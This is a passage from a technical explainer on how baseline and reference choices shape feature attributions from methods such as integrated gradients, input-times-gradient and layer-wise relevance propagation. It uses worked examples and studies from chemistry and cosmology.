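Another option for integrated gradients is to replace the straight path with a curved one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes two methods. The earlier one, Manifold Integrated Gradients, uses a generative model trained on the data to keep the path close to realistic inputs. The paper's own method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, counts distances as longer where the explained model's output changes steeply, so the shortest path tends to avoid those regions. It doesn't need a generative model, but its path may still stray from the data. The paper also notes that its sampling-based approximation of the path is noisy.

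Completeness holds on any smooth path because the chain rule still applies. But on a curved path, a feature can move away from its starting value and come back, so it can get a nonzero attribution even if its value is the same in the baseline and the input. With a black baseline, this might give a killer whale's black pixels some attribution, but it also makes the explanation harder to interpret, since the attribution no longer comes from a difference between the two images.

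### Activations inside a network

Researchers who study how a network works often attribute its output to activations, the numbers its internal units compute, instead of to input features. They may also attribute one layer's activations to those of an earlier layer. In both cases the baseline is a list of activations, and people have even less intuition about which activations are neutral than about which photographs are.

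Zero is a common baseline for a unit's activation, but it can be arbitrary. If we add 5 to the activation and adjust the constants in the next layer to cancel the change, the network still computes the same function, but an activation of zero now corresponds to −5 in the original network.

The mean activation moves along with such a shift, so it doesn't have this problem. However, feeding the mean activations of one layer into the next usually doesn't produce the next layer's mean activations. Suppose a unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and it receives −1 for half of the data and 1 for the other half. Its average input is 0, for which it would return 0, but its average activation is 0.5. If we use the mean as the baseline in each layer, the explanation of this unit starts from 0 while the explanation of the next layer starts from 0.5, so the two can't be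 joined into one account of how the input led to the output.

One way to keep the layers consistent is to run a baseline input through the network and use the activations it produces as the baseline in each layer. With a distribution of baseline inputs, one does this for each input and averages the resulting attributions, not the activations. The reference output is then the same whichever layer one explains.

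The straight line between two sets of activations can still pass through combinations that no input would produce. One can avoid this by moving the input along a straight line instead and computing the activations at each point. Every set of activations on the path then comes from an actual input, although that input may be a blend of two photographs.

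## Methods that compare with zero input by default

Some attribution methods score each feature without requiring the user to supply a baseline. Two popular ones are input-times-gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In their standard forms, both compare each feature with zero and have no setting to change this.

### Input-times-gradient

This method multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at the input:

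attribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

Gradient times input computes the gradient once, while integrated gradients computes it dozens or hundreds of times. For the delivery charge f = 10 + 2a + b, where a is weight and b is distance, gradient times input attributes 6 dollars to weight and 4 to distance at (3, 4), as any method does with the baseline (0, 0).

For other models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* traces the zero baseline to a first-order Taylor approximation, f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x). The approximation extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero. If the slope changes along the way, the scores can fail to add up to f(x) − f(0), as with the flattening function earlier.

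Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give one reason why zero seemed a neutral choice. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called the bias, and then applies an activation function. If all biases are zero and the activation function returns zero for zero, the network outputs zero for an all-zero input. In the classifiers they studied, the output was often near zero even with biases. However, a regression network that predicts temperatures around 15 °C from standardised data must output about 15 for a typical input. Standardising puts that input close to zero, so the biases have to supply most of the 15 degrees.

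### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and pass it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives, its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

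Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of unit k. The sum in the denominator runs over all units that feed k. Without biases, total relevance is the same in every layer, so the features' scores add up to f(x).

Letzgus and colleagues use an auction as an example. The item sells for the higher of two bids, x₁ and x₂, which a small network can compute exactly:

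price = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃

where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The function ReLU, the most common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the bids are 1,100 and 900 dollars, LRP works as follows:

1. The three units have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0, so they contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the price of 1,100. These are their relevances.
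2. The bids contributed 1,100 and 900 to h₁, which therefore divides its 1,000 into 550 and 450.
3. They contributed 1,100 and −900 to h₂, which adds up to 200. Its relevance of 100 is half of that, so it passes on 550 and −450.
4. In total, the higher bid gets 1,100 and the lower bid gets 0.

Input-times-gradient gives the same scores, because the price rises dollar for dollar with the higher bid and doesn't depend on small changes in the lower one. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods always agree on ReLU networks if LRP uses this rule and counts each bias as one more contribution.

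For other networks, Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP multiplies the input by a modified gradient, which replaces the slope of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input. If the function returns 0 at 0, this ratio is the average slope between zero and the current value, so LRP compares with zero inside every unit as well as at the input. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), returns 0.5 at 0. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the function's slope never exceeds 0.25. They found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for sigmoid networks.

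LRP's γ rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With γ = 2.5 in the auction network's first layer, h₂ passes on 131 and −31 instead of 550 and −450, and the bids receive 681 and 419 in total. LRP's α1β0 rule passes relevance only to inputs that contributed positively, which gives the bids 650 and 450. These happen to be the Shapley values for a baseline of two zero bids.

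*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes these rules as different choices of reference point, made separately for each unit. The basic rule compares a unit's inputs with copies that are all shrunk towards zero, while the α1β0 rule shrinks only the inputs that raise the unit's activation. Because each unit has its own reference point, users have no single input to inspect as the baseline. In the paper's test on a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables, scores from input-times-gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with those from two rules close to the basic one, but only 0.68 with those from α1β0.

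LRP also has a reference output of zero. Bach and colleagues assumed a classifier that detects an object when its output is above zero, so that zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. For a regression model, the same procedure tries to divide up the entire prediction, and then it matters what one does with the biases. The delivery charge has a constant of 10 dollars, and there are at least three ways to treat it:

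| Treatment of the constant | Weight | Distance | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it its own share | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Ignore it when dividing the 20 dollars | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Spread it evenly over the features | 11 | 9 | 0 |

Bach and colleagues spread the constant evenly in their own linear example. The last two treatments account for the full 20 dollars, but they are equivalent to comparing the delivery with impossible ones. For example, a baseline of −3 kilograms and −4 kilometres gives the scores 12 and 8.

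### When zero is informative

Suppose an insurance model sets the premium at 300 dollars plus 200 dollars for each past accident. For a driver with no accidents, input-times-gradient and LRP give the accident record a score of zero. If drivers have had 0.5 accidents on average, the clean record makes this driver's premium 100 dollars lower than average. The score of zero is correct as a comparison with zero accidents, but a user could easily think the model didn't use the driver's record.

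In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) call this problem "ignorant to zero input". They trained a network on images of circular and square frames to decide which kind covered more area. Pixels in the frames were 1 and background pixels were 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, making the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. The modified network made exactly the same predictions.

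After the shift, input-times-gradient and most LRP rules gave the bodies of the frames no credit and mostly highlighted their edges. A combination of two LRP rules also failed. It had come closest to the correct attributions before the shift, with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, but had benefited from a background of zeros whose correct attribution was also zero. One LRP variant still worked because it ignores the input values in the lowest layers and divides relevance equally among connected pixels. This makes its heatmap coarser, with a correlation of about 0.7.

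Integrated gradients also failed when the baseline stayed at zero, but users can shift that baseline along with the pixels. They can't do this with input-times-gradient because it has no baseline to shift.

### What standardising the data does

Developers often standardise each feature before training, by subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. This makes training easier, and it also changes the baseline. The standardised feature is (x − m)/s, and the slope with respect to it is s times the original slope. When input-times-gradient multiplies the two, s cancels:

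attribution = (x − m) × ∂f/∂x

With standardised data, the method compares the input with the training mean. If the average parcel weighs 5 kilograms and travels 2 kilometres, the attributions for our 3-kilogram parcel change from 6 dollars for weight and 4 for distance with the raw data to −4 for weight and 2 for distance with the standardised data. The parcel, the charge and the explanation software are the same, but weight now counts as a reason for a low charge.

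The mean is often a better baseline than zero. With the mean, the driver with no accidents gets the −100 dollars, and in Lorenz-63 the raw zero is a state that the system never reaches. But someone who reads only the attributions can't tell which baseline they are relative to. Other ways of scaling the data lead to other baselines. For example, if the developer scales each feature to run from 0 to 1, the comparison is with the lightest parcel and the shortest distance in the data.

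Standardising the outcome also affects LRP, because LRP passes relevance back from the output. A house with the average predicted price has a standardised output of zero. If the method ignores biases when it divides relevance, it has no relevance to pass back and every feature gets zero, even if a good location makes up for a leaking roof.

### Why subtracting the reference output is not enough

Suppose the seller in the auction has a minimum price of 1,000 dollars and wants to know why the item sold for 100 dollars more. Only the higher bidder was willing to pay more than that minimum, so the natural answer attributes all 100 dollars to the higher bid and none to the lower.

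To explain the price minus 1,000, we can subtract 1,000 from the bias of the network's last layer. This doesn't change the slopes, so input-times-gradient still gives the bids 1,100 and 0. For LRP, the result depends on how the method treats the bias. If the bias gets its own share, the scores of the hidden units and the bids stay the same, and the bias gets an unexplained −1,000. If the method ignores the bias, it divides 100 instead of 1,100, so every score shrinks to an eleventh. With the γ rule, the bids then get 62 and 38, in the same proportions as before.

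Some recent work avoids the problem of choosing a baseline by keeping zero. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies LRP to regression in biomechanical models and states that its reference output is zero, so readers at least know what the comparison is.

One could also use DeepLIFT, a propagation method with an explicit baseline. It runs a baseline input through the network, records every unit's activation and propagates the differences from these activations. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT reduces to basic LRP if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and its activation functions return zero for zero. With another baseline, DeepLIFT can address the seller's question, but someone has to find one that gives an output of 1,000. Its scores can also add up to the wrong total in networks that multiply activations together,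 as many networks for text and time series do.

### Retraining the network

Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to give LRP a reference output without a baseline input. The first is to train a second network, ĝ, to predict the shifted function g(x) = f(x) − ỹ, where ỹ is the reference output. The training minimises

Σₙ (ĝ(xₙ) − g(xₙ))², summed over the examples for which τ⁻ ≤ g(xₙ) ≤ τ⁺

The limits τ⁻ and τ⁺ restrict the training to a band of outputs around the reference. In the auction, limits of −300 and 300 would keep only the sales between 700 and 1,300 dollars. The network could learn the new function just by lowering its output bias by 1,000, but that would leave the scores unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues therefore freeze this bias so the earlier layers have to change.

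The second network may make the same predictions for different reasons. It may pick up a misleading shortcut that the original doesn't use, or lose one that the original does use, which would hide a fault from anyone checking the model. Letzgus and colleagues recommend retraining on data similar to the original data until the error is as low as before. One can also keep the early layers fixed, or retrain only the biases below the last layer. Even so, every new reference output requires another round of training.

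### Restructuring the network

The second method rewrites the last layers without changing what the network computes. It requires a last hidden layer of ReLU units followed by a linear output, f = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b.

The first step is to express the reference output as a set of reference activations, ãⱼ, chosen so that Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ. The shifted output is then

f − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ + b

Many sets of activations would work. Letzgus and colleagues use flooding, which sets ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t) and adjusts the level t until the sum is right. When the reference lies between zero and the prediction, as in the auction, subtracting ãⱼ leaves each unit's activation up to t and removes the rest. The idea is that large activations represent coarse effects, which the user already takes for granted, and small ones represent the details.

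In the auction, the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0, and the right level is t = 100. The reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0, and subtracting them leaves 100, 100 and 0. The unit h₁, which represents the general price level, accounted for 91% of the output when the activations were compared with zero. With the new reference, it accounts for half of the 100 dollars, and h₂, which represents the difference between the bids, accounts for the other half.

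The second step is needed because LRP has no rule for a unit that returns ReLU(z) − ã, where z is the unit's weighted input. Letzgus and colleagues replace it with three ordinary units:

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

This follows from the identity ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, which holds for any number u. Setting u = z − ã shows that the first and third terms on the right add up to z − ã. Setting u = z shows that z + ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z). The right side is therefore ReLU(z) − ã for all z and ã. For h₂, with z = 200 and ã = 100, the three terms are 100, 0 and 0.

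Running LRP on the rewritten auction network, with γ = 2.5 in the first layer and biases ignored, brings the scores much closer to the natural answer:

| Method | Higher bid | Lower bid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on the original network | 681 | 419 | 1,100 |
| Subtract 500 from each score | 181 | −81 | 100 |
| Rescale the scores | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| LRP on the restructured network | 93 | 7 | 100 |
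| Natural answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Restructuring can help only a method whose scores depend on how the network is wired. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original minus 1,000, so input-times-gradient still gives 1,100 and 0. LRP can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs. Restructuring relies on this property, which violates one of the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. The scores also depend on the LRP rule. With γ = 0 and biases ignored, the bids in the restructured network receive 302.50 and −202.50.

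Flooding also depends on the scale of each unit, even though that scale has no effect on the predictions. Suppose training had made the activation of h₁ twenty times smaller and its outgoing weight twenty times larger. The activations would be 100 and 200, with weights of 10 and ½, and the network would predict the same prices. But flooding would leave h₁ with 95% of the difference, and the bids would get 59 and 41, which is slightly worse than the result from rescaling. A large activation therefore doesn't reliably indicate a coarse effect.

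### The test on five datasets

Letzgus and colleagues tested both repairs on five small regression problems. The three synthetic problems were to predict the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function and a nonlinear function. The other two were to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and 506 housing values in Boston. For each problem, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units.

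With at most 13 features, they could compute exact Shapley values to use as the standard. They computed these for the shifted output with negative values cut to zero, which in the auction gives exactly 100 and 0. Their error measure is the squared distance from this standard, divided by the error of random scores with the right total, so an error of 1 is no better than chance. With a reference halfway between the output for zero input and the highest prediction, the errors were:

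| Problem | Rescaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Nonlinear | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston housing | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Across all problems and references, restructuring gave an error about 22% lower than rescaling did, and retraining gave an error 17% lower. Subtracting an equal amount from each score did far worse than chance at this reference, with an error of 4.9 on the maximum problem.

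The improvement is consistent but modest. With a high reference on the Boston data, the error was still 0.61 with restructuring and 0.82 with retraining. Letzgus and colleagues also found that restructuring had a larger advantage in networks with only 20 hidden units. They suggest that a larger network can spread one coarse effect over many units, each with a small activation, which flooding then wrongly treats as details.

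The test measures how well the methods agree with one particular standard. The features were standardised, so the Shapley values used as that standard compare each input with the average input. Cutting off negative outputs was a separate choice. Shapley values computed from baselines with an output of ỹ could have ranked the methods differently.

### Does retraining explain the original model?

The earlier molecule experiment, in which a new reference energy made the bonds stand out from the atoms, involved retraining SchNet, a network that represents a molecule as connected atoms. The team used a version of LRP to attribute the energy to chains of connected atoms, then added up the scores for each atom and bond.

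The original and retrained networks had average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts, so they were interchangeable by the usual standard. But when the team stretched one molecule's carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångströms, the networks predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts, a difference of about 60 times their average error.

This is probably because the training data contained only molecules in their relaxed shape. Both networks had learned to predict the energies of those molecules, but the data didn't determine what they should predict for a stretched bond. A retrained network that matches the original's accuracy, as the guidelines recommend, may therefore still behave differently on unusual inputs.

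Letzgus and colleagues cite the stretched molecule as evidence for the new reference. The retrained network's heatmap changed clearly around the stretched bond, while the original network's hardly changed. But the retrained network also predicted a larger change (2.46 electronvolts, compared with 1.45), so part of the difference between the heatmaps may come from the predictions rather than the reference. A chemist who uses the original network also needs an explanation of the 1.45 electronvolts, which the retrained network's heatmap can't provide. A simpler option is to compute the original network's scores for both shapes and subtract one set from the other. If LRP conserves relevance, the differences add up to 1.45 electronvolts, and anything that is the same in both heatmaps cancels.

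The retrained network is better evidence about the original network for relaxed molecules, because the two networks' predictions nearly agree on them. The experiment supports the claim that a network can learn a chemically sensible division of energy among bonds, but it doesn't show that the original network had learned the same division, since the two could reach similar predictions in different ways.

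### Replacing only the last layer

Later work by Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, *XpertAI* (2024), limits the retraining to the top of the network. It divides the output range into slices, so that a user can explain a prediction's rise from 40 to 60 separately from its rise from 0 to 40. Adding slices after the output is not enough for LRP, because all the relevance has to pass through the single output number, and every slice would divide its amount among the features in the same proportions.

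They therefore train a new layer that predicts each slice directly from the last hidden layer. If the original output falls within a slice, the new layer has to match it. Otherwise the new layer's prediction only has to be on the correct side of the slice. To make the new layer rely on the same hidden units as the old one, they randomly switch off some units during training and require the slices to match the original output then too. As before, they freeze the output bias.

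They tested the slices on five datasets by replacing features, in order of attribution, with values from examples whose outputs were near the reference. A quality score based on how the prediction changed was 2.5% to 50.7% higher than for ordinary LRP. For integrated gradients, which don't need the new layer, the gain was 1.9% to 10.6%. The ordinary version of integrated gradients they tested already used the average input as the baseline, while ordinary LRP had no such option, which may explain why LRP gained more on some datasets.

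The team ran a more direct test with real operating data from a wind turbine. A turbine loses power when it doesn't face the wind squarely, and the team added losses of this kind, with known sizes, to the data. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated these losses. Using five slices for the turbine's different operating ranges brought the attributions much closer to the true losses on average. Unlike the five-dataset test of retraining and restructuring, this test didn't use another attribution method as the standard.

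Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that the new layer needs careful training to preserve the original model's strategy as well as its predictions. They suggest that one might avoid needing this layer by explaining the top layers by switching units off and measuring the effect, and using LRP only for the layers below.

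## Blanking input values below a threshold

Sensor readings, photographs and maps of the sky contain many small values that are mostly noise, and developers often replace them with zero. This affects attributions, because the fill-in value takes part in the comparison with the baseline. Three operations are easy to confuse here:

- Blanking the input: someone replaces every value below a cutoff with a fill-in value, usually zero, and gives the result to the model. The attributions explain the output for the altered input.
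- Attributing through the threshold: the cutoff counts as the first step of the model, and the original values get the attributions.
- Blanking by attribution: someone computes the attributions first, then removes the features with the lowest or highest scores.

The feature with the lowest input value isn't always the one with the smallest attribution in magnitude. For f = 3a + b with the input (1, 5) and the baseline (10, 5), a gets an attribution of −27 and b gets 0. Applying a cutoff of 2 to the input values removes a, while applying it to the magnitudes of the attributions removes b.

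### One feature with a cutoff of 2

Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 1, so its output equals its input, and values below 2 count as noise. A hard threshold sets those values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so 5 stays 5. A soft threshold also sets them to zero, but subtracts 2 from the rest, so 5 becomes 3. Both outputs have a slope of 0 below the cutoff and 1 above it, but the hard threshold's output jumps from 0 to 2 at the cutoff.

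With the input 5 and the baseline 0, the hard threshold changes the output by 5. The slope is 0 on the first two fifths of the line from the baseline to the input and 1 on the rest. The average slope is 3/5 and the distance is 5, so the integrated gradients attribution is only 3. The missing 2 is the jump at the threshold, which integrating the gradient leaves out. With the soft threshold, the output changes by 3 and the attribution is 3.

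Checking completeness reveals the error, but adding steps, the usual remedy, doesn't fix it, and the sum still converges to 3. The derivation of completeness assumes that the output changes continuously along the line, and here it jumps at the cutoff. In an image, the attribution of each pixel that crosses the cutoff omits the pixel's weight times the cutoff, so with a cutoff of 2 and 1,000 such pixels of weight 1, the attributions fall 2,000 short.

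There are several ways to recover the full 5. One is to apply the threshold first and treat the resulting values as the model's input. Another is to use Shapley values, which only compare outputs. A third is to replace the jump with a steep ramp, for example from 0 at 1.9 to 2 at 2.0. Integrated gradients then work in principle, but with 20 steps the points are 0.25 apart, so a ramp 0.1 wide can fall between two of them.

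Suppose the input is 1, which is below the cutoff, and the baseline is 4, which might be the average in the training data. Without a threshold, the attribution is 1 − 4 = −3. If the developer blanks the input to 0 first, the attribution becomes −4, so a value discarded as noise is credited with a larger effect than before. With a baseline of 0, the blanked value matches the baseline and its attribution is 0.

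| Input | Baseline | No threshold | Input blanked first | Integrated gradients through hard threshold | Integrated gradients through soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree because integrated gradients use only the slopes, which are the same for both thresholds. In the second row, the hard threshold's output falls by 4, and the attribution again leaves out 2 of that drop.

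If the developer blanks all the data, the baseline should go through the same threshold as the input. Otherwise the input is compared with a value the model never receives. With a baseline distribution, the developer has to blank each baseline separately, because blanking the average gives a different result. For example, with a threshold of 2, the values 1 and 5 average 3, which stays 3 after blanking, but blanking them first gives 0 and 5, which average 2.5.

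### Measured zeros and missing values

Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline has to be a value the feature could take. A real measurement equal to the baseline therefore looks the same as the placeholder for a missing feature. A rain gauge reads 0 millimetres on a dry day, and software that fills gaps with zero also records 0 when the gauge is broken. Suppose the average is 4 millimetres and the model gives the gauge a weight of 1. With the average as the baseline, the gauge gets an attribution of −4 in both cases. This is right on the dry day, but when the gauge is broken, the −4 reflects a lack of rain that nobody measured.

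A fill-in value outside the normal range, such as −1, doesn't solve the problem unless the developer trains the model to recognise it. A linear model extrapolates, so the broken gauge gets −5.

A better option is to add a second feature, m, that equals 1 when the reading is missing and 0 otherwise. The model might then learn f = x + 4m, where x is the reading. For the broken gauge, x = 0 and m = 1, so the output is 4, the same as for an average reading. Compared with the baseline (4, 0), the reading gets a score of −4 and the missing-value feature gets +4. The reading's score is still misleading on its own, so the two scores should be added together before interpretation.

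One can also average the model's output over plausible values of the missing feature. Ancona and colleagues mention earlier work that did this for patches of images, using the surrounding pixels to guess the missing values. They rejected this method as extremely slow, only slightly better than a fixed fill-in value, and limited to images.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow a more direct way to remove an input. They process text and image patches as tokens that exchange information through attention, and masking a token's attention stops the other tokens from receiving information from it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses this attention masking to compute Shapley values for models that answer questions about images. The paper compares it with five replacements: a padding token, an average token, black patches, grey patches and blurred patches. It recommends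 masking because a replacement adds new content, and even black pixels carry information. Masking needs no fill-in value, but the model may never have been trained on images with missing parts.

### Decisions and totals

Suppose an image of a galaxy cluster has 10 bright pixels with a value of 50 and 100 faint pixels with a value of 1, for a total of 600. Blanking every pixel below 2 removes all the faint pixels and reduces the total to 500.

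A classifier that decides whether the image shows a cluster might have the logit (total − 300) / 100. Blanking lowers the logit from 3 to 2 and the probability from 95% to 88%, so the decision stays the same. It would change only if blanking removed more than 300 from the total. But with a dark image as the baseline, the attributions add up to 5 instead of 6.

A regression model that estimates the cluster's mass from its total light has no such margin, so every blanked pixel lowers the estimate. Here the mass comes out 17% too low. Retraining on blanked images can correct the average error by teaching the model to multiply by 1.2, but that factor is right only for clusters with the same share of faint light. A cluster with 200 faint pixels has a total of 700, but blanking leaves it with 500, the same as the first cluster, so the model gives both the same mass.

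### Weak-lensing maps

In cosmology, low values can contain much of the information. Matter between us and distant galaxies bends their light and slightly distorts their images, an effect called weak lensing. Astronomers use many of these distortions to map the matter. In these maps, zero means average density, positive values mark dense regions such as galaxy clusters, and negative values mark emptier regions such as voids. Keeping only high values removes a lot of noise, but it also removes every void from the map.

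Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, looked at which pixel values mattered to a network that uses a weak lensing map to predict the average density of matter in the universe and how strongly that matter clumps together. They used maps from simulations of 101 different universes, with one network trained on noiseless maps and another on maps with the noise that comes from the galaxies' own irregular shapes. They computed the plain gradient and input-times-gradient, the only two of the seven methods they tried that gave heatmaps unrelated to those of a network with random weights.

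They then squared every pixel's score, so that positive and negative scores couldn't cancel, and added up the squares for each range of pixel values:

| Pixels | Plain gradient | Input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero, maps without noise | 86% | 83% |
| Below zero, maps with noise | 13% | 2% |
| Above three standard deviations, maps with noise | 36% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range for the first row as 86–69%, but the results and conclusions have 83%.)

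Without noise, most of the squared attribution was in regions emptier than average. Noise hid much of the detail there, and the densest regions became more important. Both methods show this pattern, but the amounts differ. Input-times-gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so after squaring, a pixel at three standard deviations counts nine times as much as a pixel at one standard deviation with the same gradient. The network and the maps are the same in both columns, so the increase from 36% to 68% comes entirely from this multiplication, that is, from using a map of average density as the baseline.

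Multiplying the gradient by the input produces a dip at zero when the scores are plotted against pixel value. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues call this dip an artefact. A pixel at zero gets a score of zero because it matches the baseline, which here is a completely uniform map.

The percentages also aren't shares of the prediction. For example, attributions of 3 and 1 are 75% and 25% of their sum, but 90% and 10% of the sum of their squares.

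The study computed its scores for networks given complete maps, so the 68% doesn't justify blanking every pixel below three standard deviations. A map blanked this way would be uniform except for a few isolated peaks. The training data contains nothing like it, so the predicted density could shift by any amount.

Golshan and Bayer (2024), in *Massive νs through the CNN lens*, studied the effect of neutrino mass, which slightly suppresses the clumping of matter. They didn't have enough simulations for a regression model, so they trained a classifier to distinguish universes with massless neutrinos from those where the neutrino masses add up to 0.1 electronvolts. They used integrated gradients but don't state a baseline. Their software, Captum, defaults to zero, which was the average value of their maps after rescaling.

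The densest and emptiest pixels got the highest scores. A zero baseline biases the scores toward this result whatever the network has learned, just as it biased them toward the tropics in the climate maps. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, also peaked at extreme values in the 2020 study. This is some evidence that the pattern is real.

Without noise, Golshan and Bayer found similar scores for dense and empty regions, while the earlier study had found empty regions more important. They attribute the difference to the physical quantities involved. But the two studies also differed in attribution method, distance to the galaxies and type of model. Even Golshan and Bayer's three best networks highlighted different parts of the same map.

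The test with noise shows a problem for any cutoff. When the pixels were sorted by their noisy values, the network still gave high scores to both extremes. The pattern was much weaker when the same pixels were sorted by their true values, because many of the pixels that looked emptiest were mostly noise. A threshold on a noisy map likewise keeps some ordinary pixels whose noise was high and blanks some dense ones whose noise was low.

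### Cluster masses from images

Lin, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Cluster Masses from SDSS Multi-band Images with Transfer Learning*, estimated the masses of real galaxy clusters from images in five colour bands. Subtracting the sky's background light had made some pixels negative. The team added the same constant to all the images instead of blanking these pixels, then took logarithms and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. This keeps differences between faint pixels that a cutoff would erase.

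The study used black images as the baseline for integrated gradients because no pixel in the rescaled images is zero in all five bands. No part of an image therefore loses all attribution by matching the baseline, as the killer whale's black parts did. The black baseline also made it possible to check whether the network was relying on background noise.

This is a good argument about the input, but it doesn't establish which mass the black images correspond to. The model predicts the logarithm of the mass in units of the sun's mass, so an output of zero would mean a galaxy cluster with the mass of the sun. The black images are also the baseline for only the first of the model's two networks, which learned to recognise the colour band of an image. The second network predicts the mass from the first one's features, and its explanation starts from those features instead of the pixels.

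The average error was 0.23 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.7. If mass were proportional to light, blanking a sixth of the light would lower every estimate by 0.08. That shift would be too small to notice in a single cluster, but it has the same direction for all clusters, so it would not average out in a survey of thousands.

### Masking parts of a lens image

In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) blanked pixels by position instead of by value. Their two classifiers identify strong lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a galaxy behind them into arcs or a ring. The team set rings of pixels around the centre of each image to zero and recorded the score for the correct class.

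For images without a lens, blanking had no effect at any radius. For simulated lenses, the score fell to about 75% when the ring covered 1.3 to 2.1 arcseconds from the centre, where the arcs usually are. (The paper gives the ring's width as both five pixels and three. Three fits this range.) The difference between lenses and non-lenses makes sense, because removing light can destroy an arc but rarely creates one.

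The team also blanked discs of increasing size. For one network, the average score for lenses fell to 0.85 with a radius of 0.9 arcseconds and to 0.12 with a radius of 2 arcseconds. They conclude that about 85% of the information the network uses lies within 1 arcsecond. This looks like a mistake, because blanking the 0.9-arcsecond disc removed only about 15% of the score. Their estimate that 90% lies within 2 arcseconds is consistent with the drop to 0.12. Both estimates treat a probability as a measure of information, which is a rough approximation at best.

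### Hiding and deleting features by attribution

The mildest form of blanking by attribution is to hide low scores in a heatmap. The prediction stays the same, but the visible scores no longer add up to the total. Suppose 5 pixels have attributions of 10 each and 10,000 pixels have 0.01 each. Hiding every score below 0.1 leaves only the five pixels, which account for 50 of the total 150. If the attributions are in dollars, the user should at least see that $100 is hidden.

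A deletion test replaces the input's features with fill-in values, a few at a time, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and records the model's output after each step. If the attributions are right, the output should change quickly, and the area under the output curve summarises how quickly. An insertion test starts from an input made entirely of fill-in values and adds the real features in the same order.

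Other tests start with the lowest scores, whose removal should change little. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) replaces up to 90% of an image's pixels with the average colour, lowest scores first, and measures how long the probability of the correct class stays high. If "lowest" means most negative, the test first removes evidence against the class, which can raise the probability. If it means closest to zero, the test first removes pixels that should hardly matter. *MambaLIFT* (2026) ranks pixels by the size of their attributions, runs the test in both directions and compares the two areas.

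The result can also depend on how many features one removes. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and uses the change in output as that pixel's score. For an image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels with the highest occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels. They explain that occlusion measures each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better capture the combined effect of many pixels.

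### How the fill-in value affects the ranking

A deletion test needs a fill-in value, and this value can decide which attribution method wins. Consider f = 3a + b at the input (1, 5), with average values of 0 for a and 4 for b:

| Replacement | Change in output from altering a | Change in output from altering b | Feature to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −5 | b |
| Average value | −3 | −1 | a |
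| Add random noise between 0 and 1 | +1.5 on average | +0.5 on average | a |

In a linear model, if the baseline equals the fill-in value, replacing a feature with that value subtracts exactly its attribution from the output. The test therefore favours attributions that use its fill-in value as their baseline, so it can't show which baseline is right.

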